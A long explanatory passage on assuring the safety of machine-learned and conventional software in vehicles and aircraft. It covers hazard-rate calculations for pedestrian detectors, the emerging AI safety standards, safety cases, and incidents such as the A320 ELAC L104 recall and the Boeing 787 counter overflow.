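*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides from the SAE International and EUROCAE committee writing aviation's standard for machine learning, follows older ideas of correctness in describing a deployed model as software that is either correct or incorrect. It also treats safety as performance at a threshold with some accepted error. The two descriptions are compatible only if "correct" means that the network makes few enough errors, and someone then has to decide how many errors are acceptable.

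### Why 99.9 percent accuracy is not a hazard rate

Accuracy counts every image equally, but very few images matter for safety. Suppose a pedestrian steps into a car's path once in 100 hours of driving and is visible for one second before it is too late to brake. A detector that never reported a pedestrian in the car's path would be right on more than 99.999 percent of the images from those 100 hours.

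Engineers need to count missed dangers separately from false alarms. Salako and Muhammad give an invented log in which a car's safety monitor makes 50,000 decisions, with two false alarms and two misses. The monitor is 99.992 percent accurate, but if only 100 decisions called for braking, it missed 2 percent of the dangers.

Errors also persist from one camera frame to the next. If a dark coat hides a pedestrian from the network in one frame, it will probably do so in the next. Many misses do no harm, however, because the pedestrian is on the pavement or because the network recognises them a tenth of a second later.

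The test images may not represent the conditions on the road. A network can score 99.9 percent on pictures taken in sunny weather and do much worse in rain, and this would not show in its score.

### From missed frames to hazardous events per hour

Suppose the car's camera captures ten frames a second and the network misses a pedestrian in one frame out of 1,000. The car brakes in time if the network detects the pedestrian in at least one of the ten frames available. A hazardous event is an encounter in which the network misses the pedestrian in all ten.

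Let p be the chance of a miss on any one frame, and r the chance of a miss given that the network missed the previous frame. Assume that r depends on nothing earlier. The calculation is then:

1. The network misses the first frame with probability p, and each of the other nine with probability r, so it misses all ten with probability p × r⁹.
2. With p = 10⁻³ and r = 0.9, this is 10⁻³ × 0.387, or 3.9 × 10⁻⁴ per encounter.
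3. At one encounter every 100 hours, the rate is 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ hazardous events per hour.

The assumed correlation makes an enormous difference, although the per-frame accuracy is 99.9 percent in every row of this table.

| Chance that a miss follows a miss (r) | All ten frames missed, per encounter | Hazardous events per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (independent frames) | 10⁻³⁰ | 10⁻³² |
| 0.5 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
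| 0.9 | 3.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.99 | 9.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 9.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

If one in ten hazardous events killed the pedestrian, the third row would mean 3.9 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, nearly four times the 10⁻⁷ that the EU suggests for all deaths involving a fully automated vehicle.

Now suppose that 5 percent of encounters happen at night in the rain, where the network misses 10 percent of frames, and that the test set contained no such images. The average miss rate on the road is 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.1, or about 0.006. With the same r of 0.9, the hazardous rate rises sixfold to 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. The true rate would probably be higher, since the conditions that hide a pedestrian on a wet night are likely to last longer than a second.

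A useful requirement for the pedestrian detector would limit missed detections under stated conditions rather than specify accuracy. For example, the limit could be that when a pedestrian enters the car's path in daylight and dry weather, the network may fail to detect them within one second in at most four of every 10,000 encounters.

### Keeping the risk within limits

The example's requirement covers only daylight and dry weather. Engineers call such a set of permitted conditions the operational design domain. If the car never drove on wet nights, the hazardous rate would fall back to about 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. However, the car has to recognise when it is leaving its permitted conditions. If it failed to notice one wet night in ten, those drives would add about 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.

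Designers can also apply the strict requirement to a simpler component than the network. In the arrangement that Salako and Muhammad call doer, checker and fallback, the network proposes a manoeuvre, a checker approves or rejects it, and a fallback stops the car safely after a rejection. The checker might use laser measurements to check only whether anything solid lies within stopping distance, without having to recognise people. If it missed one in 100 of the pedestrians that the network missed, the hazardous rate would fall to 3.9 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. But if heavy rain prevented both the network and the checker from detecting the pedestrian in a tenth of those cases, the rate would be about 4.2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, about eleven times as high. The fallback must also be able to stop the car without the network's help.

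Data requirements do some of the work of a specification. ISO/IEC wants developers to derive them from the hazard analysis. If that analysis identified a child running out from behind a parked car, the developers would ask whether:

- the data include such scenes at all
- the test data cover their reasonable variations, such as night, rain and different heights
- there are enough varied examples of each
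- the network's answers stay the same when a scene changes in ways that a person would consider unimportant

Test images must also be independent of training images. If frames from one video end up in both sets, the network is tested on scenes nearly identical to those it was trained on. ISO/IEC warns of a similar problem with comparing two networks to find errors, because networks trained on the same data are likely to share the same gaps.

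Testers have to estimate the remaining error from encounters, because more frames of the same person add little information. To claim at most 3.9 × 10⁻⁴ misses per encounter at 95 percent confidence, a tester needs about 7,700 different encounters without a miss. A test with 100,000 frames of 100 pedestrians and no misses supports a limit of about 3 percent per encounter. On the road, 7,700 encounters would take 770,000 hours, so most would have to be staged or simulated. The developers would then have to show that these encounters resemble real ones.

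EASA also asks developers for generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse a network may do on new data. Such a bound is easy to calculate when the test examples are independent. If a network makes ten errors on 10,000 examples, its true error rate is below 0.17 percent at 95 percent confidence. The bound holds only while new data come from the same mix as the test data, so it does not cover conditions missing from the test data, such as rain at night.

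### Proving properties of small networks

Formal verification can cover inputs that nobody tested, if someone can state what the neural network must do. The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its table of recommended turns was so large that researchers tried replacing it with 45 small neural networks. Each had 300 hidden neurons and five inputs, including the distance and speed of the other aircraft.

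Each neuron in these networks outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Once the state of every neuron is fixed, the network is a set of linear equations, which a computer can check easily. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, far too many to try. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues described a method that leaves most neurons undecided and considers a neuron's two states separately only when it has to. They proved, for example, that some networks would never give certain wrong advice anywhere in a stated range of positions and speeds. They also found inputs on which a network violated other required properties. Some of the proofs took hours or days.

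Newer tools can handle image networks with millions of weights, but they usually prove much narrower properties, typically that slightly brightening or darkening the pixels of one particular picture will not change the network's answer. They cannot prove that a network detects every pedestrian, because nobody has a formula for which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian. ACAS Xu was suitable for this kind of proof because its inputs were a few physical quantities that engineers could write rules about.

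A proof applies only to the network that the tool examined. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that converting a network trained on powerful computers to run on a small onboard processor can introduce subtle differences. The converted network therefore needs checking on the aircraft's own hardware.

### The standards for road vehicles

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise in a car even though nothing in it has failed. Developers must look for weaknesses in the intended function and the conditions that trigger them, such as low sun blinding a camera. They must then improve the function or restrict its use, test it in known dangerous situations, search for unknown ones, and monitor cars on the road for problems. The standard does not set a numerical limit on the remaining risk, so developers must choose one and justify it.

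ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies these ideas to AI components. According to Salako and Muhammad, it adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 and gives guidance on building a convincing safety argument for AI. That argument has to cover the data as well as the network. ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster and with less agreement than a full standard.

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case for the whole autonomous product. It lists the hazards and kinds of evidence that the case must address, and it is useful because developers have to explain anything they omit. It sets no minimum performance, so a buyer cannot tell from the standard alone whether a car is safe enough.

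### The AI classes in IEC 61508

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 has almost nothing to offer a developer of neural networks, and recommends against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes to show where the existing standards can help:

- Class I technology can be developed and reviewed under existing safety standards.
- Class II needs extra methods, which developers can identify.
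- Class III has no known set of methods that would reduce the risk enough.

One product can contain components of different classes. The code libraries that run a network may be Class I, while the trained network is Class II or III. TR 5469 also distinguishes how the technology is used, from making safety decisions automatically (A1) to having no influence on the safety function (D). It is a technical report, so its guidance is not mandatory.

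The draft scope of the third edition of IEC 61508 uses the same classes. According to IEC, the standard applies to Class I software, and to Class II software together with a separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. It does not cover Class III software, but its safety integrity levels (SILs) can apply to hardware that runs any class. A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise a SIL 3 processor running a Class III network, even though the standard would not support a SIL claim for the network's decisions.

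TS 22440 will contain actual requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* says they cover AI inside safety functions, ordinary safeguards around AI, and AI used to develop or verify safety functions. BSI reports that AI specialists and functional safety specialists are writing it together. The third edition of IEC 61508, due in early 2027, relies on TS 22440 for Class II. If TS 22440 comes out later, the new edition will refer developers to requirements still in draft.

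| Document | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Published 2022 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published 2024 |
| UL 4600 | First published 2020, third edition 2023 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published January 2024, guidance only |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | In development |
| IEC 61508, third edition | Voting closed 13 November, not yet published |
| SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324 | Draft, with publication planned for 31 December |
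| EASA's first rule proposal on AI | Published November 2025 for consultation |
| EASA's third concept paper | Draft, with comments closed on 12 August |

The entry for TS 22440 is based partly on ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, which shows that comments on a committee draft of Part 3, which contains the examples, closed on 11 April.

### What aviation will accept

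The aviation standard, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe, sets objectives for collecting data, training a network, checking it and installing it. Its first issue covers only networks that learn from labelled examples before release and then stay fixed. It also stops at Level C, so a developer cannot use it if the hazard assessment gives a higher level. The committee received about 1,800 comments on its first ballot, and in August 2025 it aimed to publish in June 2026. By late October, EUROCAE's *WG-114* gave the end of December as the target. It also listed a study of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, as due in June 2027.

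The regulators don't fully agree on what evidence to require. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA dislikes the draft's emphasis on development processes and wants more evaluation of the finished network. It expects each applicant to set requirements for properties such as the network's expected error, its sensitivity to small input changes and the completeness of its data. This is the old argument about process and direct evidence, and the FAA's position is stronger here because how a careful process leads to a good result is less well understood for training networks than for writing ordinary code.

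A small Collins Aerospace project shows what approval can involve. The company developed a network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The network was rated Level D, and the pilot could ignore its advice. Collins described the network and the conditions it was intended for, explained how it had collected the data and trained the network, and supplied test results. The FAA then agreed on a method of showing compliance. The FAA did not relax its requirements for the network, even though it was only a small part of a larger system.

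EASA is writing general rules first. In November 2025 it responded to the EU's AI Act by proposing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI across aviation (NPA 2025-07). EASA (2026) lists themes that include evidence that a system works throughout its declared conditions, good data, explanations that suit the user, and a workable human role. Unmanned Airspace reported that a second proposal in 2026 would connect the specifications to the rules for each part of aviation.

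In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says that it will at first limit how critical an AI system may be and bar safety-related systems from learning in operation. Companies would have to train new versions offline, release them through a controlled process and monitor them in service. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants tighter limits. It considers systems unsuitable for use on board if nobody can follow their decisions, and says that humans must remain the only decision-makers.

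In June 2026, EASA published a draft of its third concept paper, which extends its technical guidance to reinforcement learning and to operations with no human present. Guidance on such systems does not mean they may be used at every level.

### Large models, agents and robots

Large language models can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, a problem smaller networks usually lack. Operators often set the models to choose each word partly at random, but switching this off does not always make the answers consistent. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab reported sending one model the same question 1,000 times with random choice switched off and receiving 80 different answers. The answers varied because the server processed different numbers of requests together, which slightly changed the rounding in its arithmetic.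 After the company rewrote those calculations, all 1,000 answers were identical.

Repeatability makes testing meaningful, but a repeatable answer can still be wrong. An agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) that succeeds 90 percent of the time might always fail on the same tenth of its tasks, and testing each task once would then find them. It might instead fail at random one time in ten on every task. It would then have a 43 percent chance of succeeding at any given task eight times in a row, and a single successful test would prove little about its reliability.

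In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used ideas from safety engineering to measure how reliable AI agents are. They tested 14 models and found that recent gains in ability had brought only small improvements in reliability. Newer models have appeared since, but an average success rate would still not show whether they are consistent.

Small changes in a robot's surroundings can make its machine-learned components much less reliable. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang et al., 2025) tested models that turn camera images and ordinary-language instructions into movements of a simulated robot arm. Modest changes, such as moving the camera or the arm's starting position, cut success rates from 95 percent to below 30 percent. The models also largely ignored changes to the instructions. These were simulated household tasks, and failing one is not necessarily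 dangerous, but a factory that relied on the 95 percent figure could find its robot failing far more often after someone knocked the camera.

Even 99.9 percent accuracy would be a weak basis for safety, because a robot that carried out 1,000 movements a day would make about one mistake a day. A model of this kind can plan the work if wrong movements are kept from injuring anyone by separate limits on speed and force and a stop that does not depend on the model. The safety requirement then applies to the limits and the stop.

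### AI-written code in certified software

Code that a language model writes differs from a learned component. Once written, it is ordinary source code that does not change between runs. Reviewers can trace it to requirements, and coverage tests work on it. DO-178C sets the same objectives for Level A code whether a person or a model wrote it.

Under EASA's general principle for AI tools, a tool may not need approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If a company relies on the output without such a check, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. A company could therefore let a model draft flight control code and verify the result, but it could not skip the review merely because the model was usually right.

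Verification is hard to keep independent, because a model that writes both the code and its tests may misread a requirement the same way in each. Ma and colleagues found that ordinary tests can also miss faults in AI-written code, so fast code generation will probably move much of the work to requirements, review and proof. A team that produces code ten times faster but checks it at the old speed will either wait for the checks or be tempted to weaken them.

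### Can learned components carry the highest levels?

EASA will initially accept no learned components at Levels A or B, and the committee behind ARP6983 has not agreed on guidance for them. Supporters of the limit point out that a perception network has no complete specification to check it against, that coverage tests do not reveal its weaknesses, and that nobody can run enough realistic tests to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours. There is also little experience of such networks in certified aircraft.

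Supporters of learned components can reply that nobody tests ordinary Level A software to a failure rate of one in a billion either. Regulators accept it because of the development work and the record of similar systems, and learned components cannot build a comparable record if no one may use them. Some functions, such as recognising a pedestrian, also have no good conventional alternative. Refusing to trust a network with such a function may mean doing without it, which could lead to deaths.

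That reply is a good reason to gain experience at lower levels, as the FAA is doing, but it does not supply the missing evidence. Reviewers can compare every line of ordinary Level A code with detailed requirements, and a perception network has nothing equivalent.

The case for allowing small networks with a precise job is much stronger. A network that replaces a table can be compared with the table, and a tool may be able to prove its most important properties for every permitted input. ISO/IEC accepts in principle that AI with completely explainable behaviour could count as Class I. A future standard could reasonably allow such a network at a high level while excluding a pedestrian detector.

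The dispute over perception depends largely on whether a simple checker is sufficient. Laser measurements can reveal a solid object ahead without any learning, but they cannot show that a traffic light is red or that a child on the pavement is about to run after a ball. If a car's safety depends on judgements like these, either a learned component must meet part of the strict requirement or the car must drive slowly enough that a mistake does little harm.

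## Assembling the safety case and keeping it valid after release

A safety case combines evidence, such as a hazard analysis, a budget of failure probabilities, test results and perhaps a proof, into an argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument covers one version of the software in one setting, so a change to either can invalidate it. In November 2025, airlines had to modify thousands of Airbus jets because a software update had made their flight controls susceptible to radiation.

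### What goes into a safety case

A safety case starts with a claim about the system and gives an argument for it, which rests on evidence and assumptions. A good one also records the doubts that could defeat the argument, which specialists call defeaters. For the reactor's overpressure shutdown, a short version might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The shutdown stops the feed in time on at least 999 of every 1,000 overpressures |
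| Argument | It fails only if the sensor, logic hardware, software or valve fails, and their allowed probabilities add up to 10⁻³ |
| Software evidence | 29,956 simulated demands without a failure, and a proof that the code matches its specification |
| Hardware evidence | Yearly valve tests, sensor calibration records and suppliers' failure data |
| Assumptions | The simulated demands resemble real ones, and the plant keeps to its test schedule |
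| Doubts | Residue could block the sensor's pipe, or the test oracle could share the programmer's misreading of a requirement |

Some doubts concern the claim and others only the evidence for it. If the shutdown missed a real overpressure, that would count directly against the claim. If engineers found that the test rig had simulated only slow rises in pressure, the claim might still be true, but the 29,956 tests would no longer support it.

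The plant can deal with a doubt by collecting more evidence, changing the design or weakening the claim. Regular inspections might show that residue never builds up in the sensor's pipe. If it does, the plant could move the sensor, or accept a weaker claim and add another safeguard.

### Nimrod and the chosen conclusion

People who write a safety case know from the start what it is supposed to conclude, so they can easily collect evidence that supports that conclusion and fail to look for evidence against it.

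On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot air duct. The safety case that BAE Systems had completed for the aircraft the year before should have exposed this danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems left over 40 percent of the hazards open and about 30 percent unclassified. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the work without properly checking how BAE Systems had rated the risks.

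Software played no part in the fire, but software teams can make the same mistake with a long operating record. The Nimrod's 30 years of operation were real evidence, but the RAF had modified the aircraft during that time, including for air-to-air refuelling, so part of the record predated this danger.

### Making doubt part of the case

Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases to be shorter, written by the people who run the system, and renamed "risk cases". Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, has argued that analysts should try to show that a system is unsafe, because people who look for proof of safety tend to find it.

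Assurance 2.0, which Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed in 2020, makes such doubt part of the method. Salako and Muhammad summarise it as calling for assurance that is more rigorous and continuous, treats defeaters explicitly and weighs evidence by probability. One way to weigh a piece of evidence is to estimate how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

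A shutdown program that fails on one demand in 100,000 has a 74 percent chance of passing all 29,956 tests, while one that fails on one in 10,000 has a 5 percent chance. The more reliable program is therefore about 15 times as likely to pass. If 95 percent of good programs and 80 percent of bad ones would earn a certain process certificate, a good program is only about 1.2 times as likely to earn it, so the certificate is much weaker evidence than the test result, regardless of how much documentation comes with it.

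This does not remove the bias completely, because the developers still choose which doubts to record. A long list of minor doubts, each with a good answer, can make a weak case look thorough. It helps if someone who gains nothing from an early release writes some of the doubts.

### Questions for an independent reviewer

A reviewer who checks only that every section is present will repeat QinetiQ's mistake. Better questions include:

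- Exactly which software version, hardware and operating conditions does the case cover?
- What finding would make the developers withdraw the main claim, and did they look for it?
- Which hazards are still open, and who accepted them?
- How likely is it that a dangerous system would have passed the same tests?
- Which assumption would raise the risk most if it were wrong, and who checked it?
- Do supposedly separate safeguards share a sensor, a specification or a maintenance crew?
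- What failed during development, and what did the team do about each failure?
- How will the operator find out if an assumption stops being true?

The reviewer also needs enough time to read the evidence and the authority to reject the case.

### The Airbus A320 recall

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue Flight 1230 was cruising at 35,000 feet between Cancún and Newark, in smooth air and clear weather, when its nose dropped without a command from the crew. The autopilot corrected this after four or five seconds, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the BEA, the French accident investigation agency. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent website that republishes American investigation records. The crew diverted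 to Tampa.

Airbus suspected the elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which move control surfaces on the tail and wings. Each aircraft has two. Airbus' *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), an alert to airlines dated 28 November, says that one model, ELAC B, was vulnerable to solar flares when it ran software version L104. Earlier software versions on that model did not have this problem. In the worst case, the elevators on the tail could move by themselves and overload the aircraft's structure.

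Airlines had to go back to the previous version, L103+, before each aircraft's next flight. European and American regulators made this compulsory the same day, but allowed up to three flights without passengers to reach a maintenance base. About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected. Airbus (2025) reported that fewer than 100 still needed the change by 1 December. Industry sources told RNZ (2025) that about two-thirds of the affected jets needed only the older software. On others, mechanics had to replace the computers, because some units cannot load software while installed in the aircraft. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimated that about 550 American aircraft might need the work, at three hours of labour each.

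Removing L104 may also have had a safety drawback. The headline of FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update* describes the update as designed to protect against loss of control in flight, so airlines that went back to L103+ presumably lost that protection.

EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) replaced the emergency directive on 22 July. It still bans L104 on the affected aircraft but defines the banned computers more clearly. It also lets airlines install later computers that Airbus approves, whereas the emergency directive had allowed only L103+.

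### What is known about the mechanism

EASA says a software update introduced the susceptibility and that the problem occurred on the JetBlue flight. The details are much less certain, as the July directive still calls a malfunction of the computer only a "possible contributing factor" and NTSB Reports lists the US investigation as ongoing.

A high-energy particle can flip a bit in a computer's memory, but programmers can write software that survives this. In *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, part of a mailing-list discussion, Daniels (2025) describes how the Airbus A380's landing gear software kept three copies of critical data. If a particle corrupted one, the program could restore it from the others. Daniels guesses that the developers of L104 added a function without protecting its data in this way, which would explain why L104 is vulnerable and L103+ is not. In the same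 discussion, Ladkin (2025) suggested that the L104 hardware might be different. The Airbus alert makes this unlikely, since on many aircraft the airline only had to load the older software.

The source of the radiation is also in dispute. Airbus (2025) said its analysis of the event revealed that "intense solar radiation" may corrupt flight-control data. But the University of Surrey's *Expert comment* (2025) says radiation on 30 October was normal for that altitude. Clive Dyer, one of the Surrey experts, suggested in Space.com's *Struck by a cosmic ray* that a particle from outside the solar system was responsible. If Dyer is right, airlines could not have avoided the danger by grounding aircraft during solar storms.

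A large solar event on 11 November, before the recall, briefly raised radiation at cruising altitude to almost ten times the normal level. ESA's *When the Sun disrupts aviation* quotes a space weather official who knew of no major effects on aviation. Aircraft with L104 were presumably flying at the time, which suggests that the fault is hard to trigger. This evidence is weak, though, because the peak was short and did not affect every region equally.

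BEA's notice adds that the nose probably dropped while control was switching from one ELAC to the other. A corrupted bit could have caused the switch, or the switching process could have been faulty. AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent* reports that passengers suing JetBlue, Airbus and the computer's maker, Thales, allege that the airline knew of a recurring fault during such switches. Nothing published so far confirms the allegation.

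Regulators acted before anyone had settled these questions. This was reasonable because an aircraft could have been lost, and returning to the older software was a quick way to remove the suspected cause.

### A fault that takes 248 days to appear

The Boeing 787 had a predictable fault that was almost impossible to find in short tests. A software counter in each generator's control unit overflowed after 248 days of continuous power, which put the unit into a failsafe mode. If the four main units had started together, they would have shut down together, and the aircraft would have lost its alternating-current power in any phase of flight. According to the Federal Register (2015) notice, this could lead to loss of control, and Boeing found the problem in laboratory testing.

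The notice does not give the size of the counter, but the timing suggests that it is a signed 32-bit counter, which overflows at 2³¹. If it goes up by one every hundredth of a second, that takes 2³¹ / 100 seconds, or 248.6 days.

A million one-hour tests would never reveal this fault if the system restarted before each one. Service experience can be just as misleading. If 1,000 aircraft each stayed powered for 200 days, they would log 4.8 million hours without a failure. By the usual rule, this would support a claim that the failure rate is below about 6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, yet every aircraft would lose power if left on for another 49 days.

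A tester who knows about the counter can set it close to its limit and see the overflow within minutes. Static analysis could also find the overflow.

The FAA at first required airlines to switch off the aircraft's power at least every 120 days. This left a margin, since an aircraft that missed one switch-off would have been powered for only 240 days when the next was due. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) then gave airlines a year to install corrected software. The temporary measure was acceptable for several years because the trigger was known exactly and a restart reliably removed it. No similar measure was available for L104.

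### How much old evidence survives a change

Conservative Bayesian inference lets engineers give the old record partial weight after a software change, as it did for new versions of driverless-car software. Ignoring the record would waste good evidence if the change was small, and giving it full weight would mean assuming that the change did no harm.

Suppose an earlier version of the reactor's shutdown program passed 300,000 simulated demands, and the assessor is 95 percent confident that it fails on no more than one in 100,000. The plant needs only one in 10,000. If the assessor is also 90 percent confident that the new version is no worse, and the two judgements are independent, the starting confidence c for the new version is 0.95 × 0.9, or 0.855. By the same worst-case reasoning as for the cars, the odds that the new version meets the plant's limit after n failure-free tests are:

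c / (1 − c) × e^((10⁻⁴ − 10⁻⁵) × n)

To regain 95 percent confidence, the odds must reach 19 to 1.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | New failure-free tests needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | About 2,000 |
| 90% | About 13,000 |
| 50% | About 34,000 |

Starting again without any old evidence takes 29,956 tests, so the old record saves no tests when confidence that the new version is no worse is only 50 percent. The claim that it is no worse therefore needs its own evidence, such as a review of everything the change could affect and a rerun of earlier tests. This evidence is needed even when a change is meant to improve safety, as L104 apparently was on the A320.

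The setting can also change while the software stays the same. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers a vehicle that built its record in autumn and winter and must now drive in spring and summer. An assessor may have good reason to think the chance of failure in each driving scenario is no greater than before. The paper combines the old record with weighted evidence from the new conditions, so less new evidence is needed.

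Developers can limit the harm from a wrong judgement by releasing an update in stages. Salako and Muhammad describe work by Bishop and others on this approach, in which the first release is small and each period of safe operation supports a larger one. Staged release works best for faults that appear often. Suppose an update causes a dangerous event once in ten million flight hours. A trial on 60 aircraft, each flying eight hours a day, would take 57 years on average to reveal it, while a fleet of 6,000 would take about seven months.

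### Monitoring the assumptions

Operators can look for signs that a safety case is becoming invalid without waiting for an accident. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) mentions safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether the claims in a case still hold. For the reactor, they could include these:

| Assumption | What the plant records | When to review the case |
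|---|---|---|
| Overpressure arises once in ten years | Every demand on the shutdown | Two within three years |
| Simulated demands resemble real ones | How fast the pressure rises each time | A faster rise than any on the test rig |
| The sensor reads correctly | Its difference from a separate gauge | A difference beyond the calibration limit |
| The software matches the tested version | The version after each maintenance visit | Any mismatch |

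The plant should choose the thresholds before it sees the data. Otherwise, managers under pressure to keep production going may explain away each bad result.

Reporting rules extend this monitoring across an industry. American aircraft manufacturers must report certain failures to the FAA within 24 hours of determining that one occurred. In Europe, aviation staff generally have 72 hours to report a serious occurrence. Medical device makers normally have 30 days to tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about a death or serious injury that their device may have caused, but only five working days if they must act to prevent a serious risk to the public. EASA's A320 directive also invites reports of similar faults on other aircraft, which could have the same weakness.

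Incident reports are useful only if they contain enough detail. For a flight computer, investigators need to know the software version, the recorded inputs and whether the system switched to a backup. A note saying only that the crew "reset the computer" would hide a pattern of switching faults.

### Rules for software updates

Carmakers can change the software in a million vehicles overnight, so regulators check how they manage updates as well as what each update does. UN Regulation No. 156, which applies in Europe and many other countries, requires a carmaker to have an approved system for managing updates. The carmaker must record which software versions each vehicle has and work out whether an update affects anything that regulators approved. If it does, the carmaker may need a new or extended approval before releasing the update. If an over-the-air update fails, the vehicle must return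 to the previous version or go into a safe state. If installing an over-the-air update while driving could be dangerous, the carmaker must ensure that the vehicle cannot be driven during installation.

These rules protect well against interrupted or unauthorised updates, but less well against a faulty update that installs correctly, as L104 did on the A320. To catch such a fault, regulators still depend on the manufacturer's judgement of what the change could affect.

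The FDA lets device makers get approval for some changes in advance. In a predetermined change control plan, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, the methods it will use to develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release those changes without a new application. The usual rules apply to any other change. These plans suit machine-learned software, which developers often want to retrain.

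Suppose a program detects strokes on brain scans, and its maker plans to retrain it for new scanners. The plan could require every new version to detect at least 95 percent of the strokes in a fixed set of test scans. Comparing each version only with the previous one would be risky, because if each update were allowed to miss half a percentage point more strokes, ten updates could lower the detection rate by five points. The maker also needs fresh test scans from time to time, because developers gradually tune the program to the scans they test it on repeatedly.

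### When to ground or recall

The FAA issues an airworthiness directive when it finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist or develop in other products of the same design. Car regulators order a recall for a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety. Every copy of the software has the same fault, so it is easy to establish that the problem extends beyond one product. It is harder to decide whether people may keep using the product until a correction is ready.

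One way to decide is to estimate the harm expected during the wait. Suppose a fault could destroy an aircraft once in ten million flight hours, and 6,000 affected aircraft each fly eight hours a day:

1. The fleet flies 48,000 hours a day.
2. The expected number of losses is 48,000 × 10⁻⁷, or 0.0048 a day.
3. Over a 30-day wait, this comes to 0.14 losses, or about a one in seven chance of at least one.
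4. Over a year, it comes to 1.75.

With 60 aircraft, the 30-day figure would be a hundred times lower, but each passenger would face the same risk per hour. A regulator that looks only at the total could leave the passengers of a small fleet in too much danger, so it also needs a limit on individual risk.

The estimate is often very uncertain just after an incident, when investigators may have a single event and no confirmed mechanism. Whether a safe temporary measure is available then matters a great deal. Restarting the 787 took an hour's labour, and most A320s could go back to older software within hours. For less serious faults, regulators may accept a long wait. AirPro News' *Boeing 737 MAX Navigation Glitch Delays Fix Until 2028* (2026) reports such a delay for a navigation fault found in 2024.

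The 737 MAX shows the danger of relying on a weak temporary measure. In December 2018, after the Lion Air crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if MCAS was not corrected, according to the House Transportation Committee. The FAA had already told airlines to remind pilots of the procedure for runaway trim, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. This measure depended on pilots responding as expected, which had not happened on the Lion Air flight. A second 737 MAX crashed three months after the analysis, and the United States then grounded the aircraft for 20 months.
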